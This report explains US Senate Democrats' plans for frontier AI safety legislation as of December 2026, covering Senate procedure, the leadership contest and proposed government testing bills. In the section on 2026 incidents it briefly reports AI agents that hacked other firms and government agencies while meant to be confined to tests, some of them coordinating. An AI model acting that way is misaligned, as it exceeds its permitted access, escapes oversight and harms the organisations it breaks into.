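# Senate Democrats' Plans for Frontier AI Safety Rules Before Taking Control in January 2027

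## How the Senate works and what changes in January 2027

Democrats won control of the United States Senate in the elections of 3 November 2026 and take over on 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins. Many of them want federal safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence models. No binding federal law of that kind exists, and Senate Democrats have not agreed on a single bill. Individual senators' proposals differ on who should test the models, what companies should owe people harmed by their products, and how far the states may go on their own. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer of New York, has promised comprehensive legislation. Any bill would have to get past Republican senators and President Donald Trump, who opposes mandatory rules.

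### Frontier models and the meaning of "safety"

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time, so the group changes as new models appear. A statute needs a more fixed definition, and each bill sets its own. The administration's definition depends on a classified test of hacking ability. Under an executive order of June 2026, three federal agencies devise the test and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, from the law firm McDermott. New rules would bind the few American companies at or near the frontier, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, with Microsoft developing models of its own.

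"Safety" has a narrower meaning in these debates than in ordinary speech. Voters also worry about jobs, electricity bills and the water that data centers use, and Democrats have plans for some of those problems too. Frontier safety proposals deal mainly with three other dangers:

- Cyberattacks. A model that can find and exploit flaws in software could help a criminal or a hostile state break into a bank or a power grid.
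- Biological and chemical weapons. A model might give a novice the expert help that such weapons have always required.
- Loss of control. An AI system might act in ways its makers did not intend and could not stop.

The danger that AI will help people make weapons is hard to measure. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, worked with the government's testing center on a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale then tried the questions on about 30 frontier models, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. The models were right about half the time, and the best of them about two-thirds of the time. More worrying, they usually answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially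 dangerous. These results are evidence that the models know the chemistry and have weak safeguards, but a written test cannot show whether a novice could make a weapon with the answers.

### The incidents of 2026

Loss of control became a news story in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google admitted that their programs had hacked other firms and government agencies while supposedly confined to controlled tests, according to the AFP report in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). One episode involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. OpenAI described how autonomous agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had coordinated during it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), an August issue of a Fortune newsletter, reported this news and noted that more hacks by AI agents were coming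 to light.

By September technology executives had added to the alarm by suggesting that the industry slow down or risk losing control of what it was building. Members of Congress quickly voiced concern, but in mid-September neither party had settled on a plan and no bill had enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the companies could "self-regulate" and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China. Trump called the issue a "hoax". Some Republican senators disagreed. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected that word, though he wanted industry to take the first steps, and Josh Hawley of Missouri already had a testing bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut.

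An October Reuters poll gave advocates of regulation some encouragement. It found that most US voters favor new federal rules for AI and believe that Trump's officials and Congress underrate its dangers. The Reuters article that cites the poll, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), gives no percentages, question wording or sample size, so it is good evidence that voters lean toward regulation but poor evidence of how strongly. Voters who want new rules may also be thinking of electricity prices rather than biological weapons.

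AI safety has become a top priority among Democratic senators, at least. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for party leader and listed three priorities for the next two years: "affordability, accountability, and AI safety" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wrote that the Senate was acting too slowly and that experts saw a growing risk of a catastrophic incident in the short term.

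### What the federal government does now

The new majority inherits a system in which frontier AI developers submit their models for testing voluntarily. A developer that refused would not break any federal frontier safety law. Several states have passed their own AI laws, which a December 2025 executive order sought to restrain.

The government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI hereafter), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute. By late October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has told agencies to use the term (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*,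 2026).

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The official announcement, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, provides for joint research and evaluations before deployment. The government therefore already sees some models before the public does, though no statute requires developers to allow this.

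CAISI is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to a November investigation by the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In April, the administration hired and fired one director within days. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now filling in. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury the center's findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it more influence and money.

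A second testing arrangement grew out of the June order, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the classified cyber test and design a voluntary framework around it. It expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Pillsbury stressed to its clients. In early August the leading companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework, under which the government can review frontier models. The administration decided not to publish the framework, and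 it was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge which models it covers or how demanding it is.

The most visible federal step came on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign. The accord runs to fewer than 400 words and commits each company to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quoted from the text:

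- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the aims their makers intended) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company ensures that its models do not hack other systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
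- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

Many Democrats want independent evaluation, in which people a company does not control test its models or safety practices. The accord's outside audit resembles this, but each company finds its own auditor, and the reports go to its own board. None of the four commitments requires a company to tell the government about a serious failure. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and no stated way to hold a company liable for a breach. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Musk, one of the signers, said the executives had in effect agreed to "grading each other's homework". Eric Barbry, a French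 lawyer whom AFP interviewed, doubted that audits would prevent incidents, but he thought a voluntary code still had some value as calls for regulation grew. The accord's last paragraph says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and a senator drafting a bill can quote that line to the six companies and the president.

### The new majority

Democrats will hold 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, the number Schumer used on 3 December in the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026). That count includes independents who sit with the Democrats, such as Bernie Sanders of Vermont. When Hickenlooper wrote on 19 November that Democrats "could hold as many as 56 seats", one contest, in Alaska, was still unsettled. Alaska certified Mary Peltola's victory on 23 November, and the Republican incumbent,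 Dan Sullivan, conceded the next day, according to Hutzler (2026), in *GOP's Sullivan concedes Senate race after Alaska certifies Peltola's win*. Sullivan accepted the certified result but pointed to federal and state investigations that were still under way. Peltola's seat was the ninth that Democrats took from Republicans. The first eight were already the party's largest midterm gain in the Senate since 1986, according to Higham (2026), in *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory*. Democrats also won the House of Representatives.

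The majority party controls the Senate's agenda because its leader decides which bills come to the floor and when. A bill the leader ignores rarely gets a vote. Republicans had that power in September, when their second-ranking senator, John Barrasso of Wyoming, said he did not expect an AI measure to reach a vote, citing a tight timetable and other priorities.

The majority party also chairs every standing committee, a permanent committee that can consider bills and send them to the floor. The chair calls hearings, picks witnesses and schedules the markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The majority normally has more members on each committee, so Democrats will usually be able to approve a bill there without Republican votes. A Democrat will also replace Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who has chaired the Commerce Committee and led its work on AI, in January.

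Committees can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. In October senior Democrats on House committees asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and to report cases in which AI tools had taken actions their designers did not intend. Because they were in the minority, they could not compel the companies to answer. From January, Democratic committee leaders in both chambers will be able to do so, subject to each committee's rules. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has already called for AI executives to testify under oath. Hearings and document demands don't need Trump's signature, so they are the part of the Democrats' program most likely to happen early.

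### From a bill to a law

Passing a bill is much harder. A senator introduces it, and it goes to a committee. If the committee approves it, the majority leader can bring it to the floor, where it can pass in two main ways.

The quick way to pass a bill is by unanimous consent. The leader asks the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote, and it passes unless any senator, from either party, objects. The Senate handles a lot of uncontroversial business this way, but a bill that puts new duties on some of the country's richest companies would probably draw an objection.

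The slower route runs through debate, which Senate rules leave almost unlimited. Opponents can keep a bill from a final vote simply by refusing to let debate end, a tactic known as the filibuster. The remedy is cloture, the vote that ends debate on a bill. It takes several steps:

1. Sixteen senators sign a motion to end debate.
2. The Senate votes on the motion two session days later. It needs three-fifths of all senators, which is 60 when no seat is vacant.
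3. If the motion succeeds, the Senate may spend up to 30 more hours on the bill.
4. The Senate then votes on the bill itself, where a simple majority is enough.

Opponents can force this sequence twice, once over whether to take up the bill and again over whether to pass it. A party with 56 seats needs at least four votes from the other side. A special procedure lets budget bills pass without 60 votes, but it is limited to taxing and spending, so safety duties for AI companies would be hard to include. Senators could also change the filibuster. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who favored adjusting it, lost the leadership vote to Schumer on 1 December, reportedly by 38 to 12, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Stanton (2026), in *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*, interprets the result as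 members choosing the more moderate candidate over one who wanted sweeping changes. The 60-vote rule therefore looks likely to survive into the new Congress.

A bill must next pass the House in identical words before it goes to the president. If he signs it, it becomes law. If he vetoes it, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes.

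Congress often tries to get a measure past a reluctant president by attaching it to a bill he needs, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try this with AI rules. The Senate would still have to pass the larger bill, and the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto, but he has more to lose by rejecting it than by rejecting a standalone AI bill.

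Each Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not become law by its end normally lapse. Their sponsors can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee. John Thune of South Dakota, the outgoing Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, got an AI bill through committee in the Congress that ended in January 2025, but it went no further. In September 2026 they were still working on a successor and had not released its text. The AI safety bills that senators introduced in 2025 and 2026 will also lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes them in its last four weeks.

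## AI in the contest between Schumer and Van Hollen

Bills from the old Congress lapse on 3 January, so the incoming majority leader will have a large say in which AI proposals the Senate takes up first. A leader's agenda is, in practice, a set of promises about which subjects will get time on the Senate floor, and roughly when. It contains no legal text for a committee to amend, and it does not commit the leader's colleagues to vote for anything. When the Democratic caucus (the party's senators and the independents who sit with them) met on 1 December, its members chose a leader but did not vote on an AI program.

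AI was still a major issue in the campaign for the job. Van Hollen built much of his case on AI, and Schumer's office responded by describing what Schumer planned to do.

### The contest from 12 November to 1 December

Democrats were criticizing Schumer before Van Hollen began campaigning on AI. In March 2025 Schumer voted with Republicans to keep the government funded, and many Democrats complained that he was not fighting Trump hard enough, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). That November eight Senate Democrats broke with their party to end a record-long shutdown. Schumer had opposed the deal, but some House Democrats blamed him for failing to keep his caucus united, and liberal groups were already promoting Van Hollen as his replacement, WJBC (2025) reported. By August 2026 half a dozen viable Senate candidates were threatening to oppose Schumer as leader, according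 to Semafor's *Michigan primary adds to Schumer's future headaches*. One of them, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, wanted Van Hollen as leader instead.

Van Hollen entered the race on 12 November, nine days after the election. He said voters had called for a change from Trump's policies and from "the status quo that isn't working for working people" (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He turned to AI at a news conference in the Capitol on 19 November, calling for mandatory safeguards on AI companies and for making them liable for harm their products cause. He also wanted to change congressional procedure so that bills opposed by powerful companies could not languish indefinitely. He said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) described the remarks as one of the clearest policy distinctions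 yet between the two men.

Hickenlooper sent his letter to both candidates the same day. Van Hollen answered in a three-page letter dated 22 November, which he also posted on X. A Schumer spokesperson gave Newsweek a statement promising comprehensive legislation, but his office did not respond point by point. Schumer wrote on X that he already had the votes to remain leader.

While Van Hollen campaigned in public, Schumer held private conversations with senators, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). His allies argued that the party's gains vindicated his candidate recruitment and campaign strategy, and they pointed to his experience dealing with Trump. Schumer won the secret ballot on 1 December, in what ABC News noted was the first contested election for Senate Democratic leader in more than three decades.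 The two men appeared together afterwards, and Van Hollen promised to work with Schumer on a "populist agenda".

### Hickenlooper's requests

In an interview shortly before he wrote, Hickenlooper favored racing China on AI while regulating frontier models the way nuclear weapons and airplanes are regulated, according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026). He also thought that data centers should pay for their own upgrades to the electricity grid.

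His letter of 19 November fits on one page. He wrote that the next leader "should have a day-one plan for responsible regulation" and named what he wanted from it, according to the text from Senator Hickenlooper's office:

- Independent evaluation. The leader should back policies that support a "robust third-party evaluation ecosystem", meaning a supply of outside organizations able to test models. Hickenlooper did not say whether companies would have to submit to the tests.
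- National security. The plan should reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- Accountability. It should set "clear rules of the road" for AI companies. He left open whether a regulator or the courts would enforce them.
- Competition and open source. The Senate should examine how best to promote both. Open-source developers publish their models for others to use and modify.
- Self-improving AI. The Senate should consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement.
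- A select committee. The Senate should consider creating one for AI, with enough power and resources to keep pace with the technology. It would work alongside the existing committees.

In the letter, Hickenlooper was firm about evaluation, security and accountability, but he only asked colleagues to consider the ban and the new committee. The letter therefore does not show that he had decided to support a ban.

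He also made a political argument, writing that Democrats have a "two-year audition" before the presidential election and that a select committee would show voters the party could be trusted on AI. He asked for an open discussion within the caucus, which suggests that senators had not yet agreed on a plan.

### Van Hollen's three steps

Van Hollen's reply gave Hickenlooper most of what he had asked for, and in places went further. He divided his program into what he called "three buckets", which Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen AI Plan* (2026) quoted at length:

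1. Move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate immediately.
2. Set up a bipartisan joint committee, with members from both chambers, to coordinate the response to AI.
3. Empower the existing committees to carry out "critical oversight".

Most of the policies fall under the promise to move bills immediately. Van Hollen wanted to protect households and small firms from the power costs that data centers add, and to crack down on AI scams. For national security, he proposed stronger export controls, which limit foreign sales of American technology such as advanced chips.

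His safety proposals were more specific than Hickenlooper's and would require independent evaluation of the leading companies' practices as well as their models. An evaluator could therefore examine how a company runs its tests and secures its systems, which a test of the finished model might not reveal.

Van Hollen also wanted developers to be liable for risks from their internal work, including models they never intend to release. That would greatly extend a rule about products. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 caused damage without anyone having to buy or download a model, so a law that applied only when a company released a product could fail to cover similar accidents.

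Two accounts of the letter differ on self-improving AI. Giella reported that Van Hollen wanted key legislation to prohibit recursive self-improvement, but in the sentence Bot Mutiny quoted, he wrote only that the joint committee "should urgently examine whether to prohibit" it. Bot Mutiny is a small outlet, but a direct quotation is better evidence than a paraphrase. The quotation puts Van Hollen close to Hickenlooper, who also treated a ban as worth serious study without committing to one.

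Giella summarized several smaller proposals in the letter. Van Hollen wanted more transparency about how the AI industry finances itself, along with workplace protections and policies for economic security. He would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, whose experts advised Congress on science and technology until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The office would give senators technical advice that did not come from the companies or the White House. Senators need such advice more now that CAISI has stopped publishing its safety reports.

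Van Hollen wrote that "we should work to enact basic safety measures in the first 100 days", which would mean by about mid-April 2027. The word "enact" implies a finished law, not just a Senate vote. Bot Mutiny pointed out that the letter included no bill text, cost estimate or penalty. The letter also named no agency to enforce the rules and did not define a "leading" company. Somebody would have to settle these details before a committee could vote on mandatory evaluation, so 100 days would have been very tight even with a willing president.

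Van Hollen partly answered this when he complained about procedure. His example of a bill that deserved full consideration by the Senate was the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. The bill, sponsored by Amy Klobuchar and the Iowa Republican Chuck Grassley, would stop large online platforms from favoring their own products over rivals'. "One person should not have the power to stop it," Van Hollen wrote of the way the Senate handles such bills. That complaint could apply to a senator who objects to unanimous consent or to a majority leader who keeps a bill off the floor.

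The example was awkward for Schumer either way. In 2022, as majority leader, he declined to give Klobuchar's preferred antitrust bill against the big technology companies a floor vote, The Washington Times (2023) reported. The following March, Klobuchar complained at a hearing that Congress had produced nothing on privacy, online platforms or AI, and lamented the influence of industry lobbyists. She did not single out Schumer, and the two later thanked each other for their work on AI. But the episode gave Van Hollen grounds to argue that bipartisan support is not enough to get a technology bill a vote.

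### Schumer's record on AI

Schumer had been working on AI policy for more than three years by the time Van Hollen challenged him. In a June 2023 speech to a Washington think tank, he promised, as majority leader, "exceedingly ambitious" bipartisan legislation. He wanted it to protect elections from AI-generated misinformation, shield workers and intellectual property, prevent exploitation by algorithms, guard against "bad actors", and promote American innovation, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). He gave no details of a bill.

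Majority leaders do not usually take personal charge of a policy subject this way, as the AP observed in Fortune (2024). Schumer formed a working group with Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The group arranged briefings for senators and then a series of closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and former Microsoft chief Bill Gates attended the first, in September 2023.

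Axios (2024) reported that some senators objected to holding the forums behind closed doors and to a rule that kept senators from asking questions. Schumer's spokesperson replied that the forums were meant to build consensus and to "supplement the traditional committee process". The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group gave the same reason in its own account, explaining that AI does not fall neatly within any single committee's jurisdiction, so senators needed some shared understanding before the committees drafted bills.

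The result was a 31-page roadmap, published in May 2024. It set out eight priorities for the committees and called for $32 billion a year in federal AI funding and a comprehensive data privacy law, according to MeriTalk. The commentary *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* shows that the roadmap also supported funding for AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and for the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. CAISI's small budget today shows how little came of that recommendation.

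The roadmap was guidance for the committees that were to write the legislation. Critics thought even the guidance favored the companies. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tech Policy Press that a process featuring the leaders of the richest AI companies had done little to address the democratic problems of governing the technology. Frank Torres, an AI fellow at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, called the document "weighted heavily towards industry", according to Roll Call's *Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024). By then Republicans had won the Senate, and Schumer lost control of the floor in January 2025 without having passed the ambitious legislation he had promised.

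The dates give some support to Van Hollen's charge that Schumer moved slowly. The roadmap came eleven months after Schumer's speech, which left the Senate less than eight months before the Congress ended. A majority leader who wanted an early vote on AI safety could have pressed the committees for bills sooner. But Republicans held the House throughout those two years, and any Senate bill that faced a filibuster needed Republican votes too, so nobody can know whether a faster leader would have produced a law.

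The charge is weaker for 2025 and 2026, when Republicans decided what reached the floor. As minority leader, Schumer criticized Trump for dismissing concerns about AI safety. He called on the administration to brief senators on its plans for testing frontier models, on chip exports and on AI-enabled cyberattacks, but he could not compel officials to answer.

Schumer's spokesperson responded to the charge by telling Newsweek that he had spent months with incoming committee chairs and other members preparing an AI agenda that would "hit the ground running" in January. The spokesperson said the legislation would build on senators' earlier work and address risks to "our national security, workers and consumers" while keeping the United States at the forefront of innovation. The spokesperson did not mention mandatory evaluation or liability, and referred to consumers only in general terms, without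 committing Schumer to lowering electricity costs, which Van Hollen had put near the top of his list.

### Schumer's timetable since the vote

On 6 December, five days after his victory, Schumer announced that he would retire from the Senate when his term ends in early 2029. The next day he set out an agenda in a floor speech and an interview with the Associated Press. He had drafted it after meeting current Democratic senators and all the incoming ones. The agenda included AI, but not near the top.

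Schumer has divided the work into three phases, which Nichols (2026), in *Schumer's Project 2029*, described:

- In the first 100 days the Senate would vote on what he regards as quick "down payment" bills. They include a higher minimum wage, the repeal of Trump's tariffs, an end to the war in Iran and a ban on stock trading by members of Congress.
- In the first six months committee chairs would write more complicated legislation, including guardrails for AI and an expansion of Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans.
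- Over the full two years Democrats would prepare larger measures for a Democratic president to sign in 2029. The main subjects are taxes, care for children and the elderly, immigration, and campaign finance.

AI comes in the middle phase because, Schumer said, such bills need more time in committee. WGAU's *Schumer says Democrats will launch majority with bills on stock trading* (2026) quoted him describing the early bills as "simple things that you can draft, things that we can get done". Rainey (2026) reported in *Schumer Lays Out Senate Democrats' 2027 Agenda* that AI regulation topped the list for later in 2027. The two timetables suggest that chairs would draft AI bills by about July and Schumer would bring them forward in the second half of the year.

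Van Hollen wanted basic safety measures in law within 100 days, while Schumer, who won, has reserved those days mostly for other issues. This is the clearest practical difference between their plans. Schumer's early bills to lower costs deal with wages, health insurance, tariffs and gasoline prices, and published accounts of them do not mention data-center electricity. Senators who share Hickenlooper's fear of a near-term catastrophe may find this order hard to accept.

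There are still good reasons not to rush. A rushed law on AI testing could cover the wrong models or give the job to an agency without the staff to do it. An early Senate vote would also achieve little if the bill then failed for lack of Republican support. Schumer has not put AI among the measures that must wait for a Democratic president, which suggests he sees some chance of progress while Trump is in office.

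Schumer's method resembles the one that disappointed his critics in 2024. In both, the leader sets priorities and the committees write the bills. Democrats will now chair those committees with a larger majority, and Claims Journal reported in early November that they were already planning a large number of bills on AI systems and data centers. Schumer has less need for another round of forums to find ideas, but he needs to turn many senators' bills into the comprehensive legislation his office promised. He has not yet said which kinds of safety rules it would contain.

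### What the 38–12 vote shows

The evidence does not show that 38 senators voted for caution on AI and 12 for strict rules. *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026) reports that current and incoming Democratic senators took part and outgoing ones did not. One problem is that the reported votes add up to 50, six fewer than the caucus will have in January. ABC News could not establish whether some senators were absent or abstained.

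The ballot was secret, so only some of Van Hollen's supporters are publicly known. Six current or incoming senators had declared for him beforehand, including Bernie Sanders, Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. Peter Welch of Vermont and Ed Markey of Massachusetts said afterwards that they had voted for him too. Welch said thousands of Vermonters had told him it was time for meaningful change. Markey thought it was important for the caucus, especially its newest members, to have a choice. Neither gave AI as a reason in the explanations Lee quoted.

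Senators had many other motives. MPR News reported that some resented how few chances for promotion they had had during Schumer's long tenure, and that others wanted a younger and more dynamic messenger. Some withheld public support for Schumer while they negotiated over committee seats or leadership posts. Adam Hamilton, the senator-elect from Kansas, had said during his campaign that he would not back Schumer, but he did not endorse the more left-leaning Van Hollen either.

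The two candidates also agreed on most issues, and both had promised comprehensive AI legislation. A senator who wanted mandatory testing did not have to vote for Van Hollen to get it, and might have thought Schumer better able to pass a bill.

Slotkin's support for Van Hollen is the best argument that AI mattered to some of his supporters. On 7 December she called for an immediate pause on developing advanced AI models and building data centers (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). That goes well beyond anything in Van Hollen's letter. But she is one senator, and her position on AI does not show why she preferred him. The bills senators have sponsored are a much better guide to the rules they want.

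## Government testing of AI models before release

Three Senate bills would require companies to let the government test their most capable AI models before the public can use them. CAISI and the White House now arrange such testing, but companies take part voluntarily. Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, introduced one bill in July 2026 and brought a second to the Senate floor in September with Brian Schatz of Hawaii. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the third a year earlier. The bills assign the testing to different agencies, and the two with published texts cover different models and set very different fines.

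### Access, audits and licenses

A pre-release access rule requires a company to give the government a model for testing a set number of days before release. Once those days have passed, the company may release the model, whatever the testers have found.

Licensing is stricter because the company must wait for permission. American drug makers, for example, cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, however long that takes.

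Unlike government testing, independent evaluation is usually done by a private firm or nonprofit that the AI company does not control. Illinois was the first state to require annual third-party audits of frontier models, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. The full name of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, includes "Independent Evaluation".

A law could require both government testing before release and yearly private audits. Government testers may know classified details about weapons or foreign hackers that a private auditor would never see. An auditor who comes back every year can check whether a company follows its own safety rules between releases, which a single test of a finished model would not show.

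In remarks that the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) published in July, Warner compared mandatory testing to the safety standards for drugs and cars. Drug makers need permission to sell their products, while carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards and may face a recall later. The comparison is loose because Warner's July bill requires neither permission nor compliance with binding safety standards. His September bill does set binding standards, so it is closer to the rules for cars.

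### Warner's bill of July 2026

Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061) would create the first federal requirement for government access to AI models before release. In the speech he prepared for the bill's introduction, he argued that the worst national security failures often come when the government recognizes a threat but waits for a crisis to act, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

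The bill covers any model, or combination of models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

Under the bill, a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would decide what counts as high performance. Five federal agencies and officials would choose members, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, some of them from AI companies. Members could not take part in decisions that would directly benefit them or their employers. The board would develop and periodically revise tests to identify dangerous abilities.

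For a company with a covered model, a release would go roughly like this:

1. At least 21 calendar days before putting the model on the market, the company gives the Artificial Intelligence Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it. The center gets the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and the files and software it needs to run the model.
2. The NSA can test the model in a secure environment. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, can use the same environment to see how the model would affect their systems.
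3. The NSA shares security guidance, which the company is free to ignore.
4. The company enters the model in a NIST registry, though it can contest the need to do so, and then releases it.

Infrastructure operators might gain the most from this. A utility that learned in February what a new model could do to its network would have a few weeks to fix the worst flaws, even if the model came out on schedule in March.

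The law firm King & Spalding described the result as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime" in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Its lawyers also found several gaps. Release does not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and the bill has no procedure for tests that need more than 21 days or for settling disagreements over results. It also does not specify how a company would take part in a classified review of its own model.

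Giving the job to the NSA has advantages, since the agency is expert in computer security and used to handling secrets, while CAISI has little money. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and the bill's access clause does not limit what else the agency may do with a model that is good at finding software flaws. Federal agencies already have a joint procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for their own use. Warner's bill would not resolve the NSA's conflict of interest, but it would have the director of national intelligence report to Congress on how many flaws AI is finding and whether the faster pace changes the case for disclosure.

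A company that failed to provide access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day its model was available without the NSA's guidance. The bill sets no fine for failing to register. Before suing, the attorney general would have to notify the company and give it seven days to withdraw the model and hand it to the NSA.

This grace period is a weakness because a company could apparently skip the 21 days, release its model, wait for the government's letter and then comply without paying anything. Withdrawing the model would still embarrass the company and lose it sales. But if the company had published the model's weights for anyone to download, a withdrawal would have little effect, since people would already have copies.

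Incident reporting would stay voluntary. NIST would have a year to set up a system through which companies, researchers and others could report failures in confidence, along with a public database that hides the names of those affected. Confidentiality may encourage reports of minor problems, but it is less likely to persuade a company to report a failure that could drive away customers or bring a lawsuit.

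PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee on the day Warner introduced it. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists no cosponsors. Warner offered a stronger bill ten weeks later.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, *S. 2938* (2025), on 29 September 2025. It is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, and a second Republican, from Tennessee, also supports it.

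The bill would put the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, in charge of testing. It covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to LegisLetter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

Developers of covered systems would have to join the department's program and provide any materials it requested, which could include the model's code, training data, weights and design details. Under Warner's bill, developers would provide only what the NSA needs to run a model. Training data and code could also help the department understand why a model behaves as it does, but they are among a company's most valuable secrets.

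Under the bill, the department's staff would try to get past a model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those real attackers use. The program would also include classified tests and third-party assessments. Developers would receive formal reports on the results.

The bill would bar anyone from deploying a covered system without complying with the program, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. It defines "deploy" to include selling a system, giving outsiders access to it and releasing it as open source. The bill does not set a number of days for handing over a model.

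The government could therefore block a release if the company refused to take part, but LegisLetter's summary describes no power to block one because of bad results. This distinction may matter less in practice, because the department decides which materials to request. An official who wanted to delay a release could keep requesting more materials, and a company that stopped responding would lose its right to deploy.

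*Review* (2025), an October 2025 post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, reached a similar conclusion. It acknowledged that the bill gives the department no formal regulatory authority over AI developers, but argued that requiring them to provide information or face fines amounts to regulation and would certainly lead to more. It also noted that the bill provides no new funding. Without it, the department might struggle to hire people who can test frontier models, since AI companies want the same people.

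Hawley and Blumenthal expected the program to lead to permanent oversight. The energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for long-term oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on standards or licensing. The department would also develop options for the most extreme cases, up to nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

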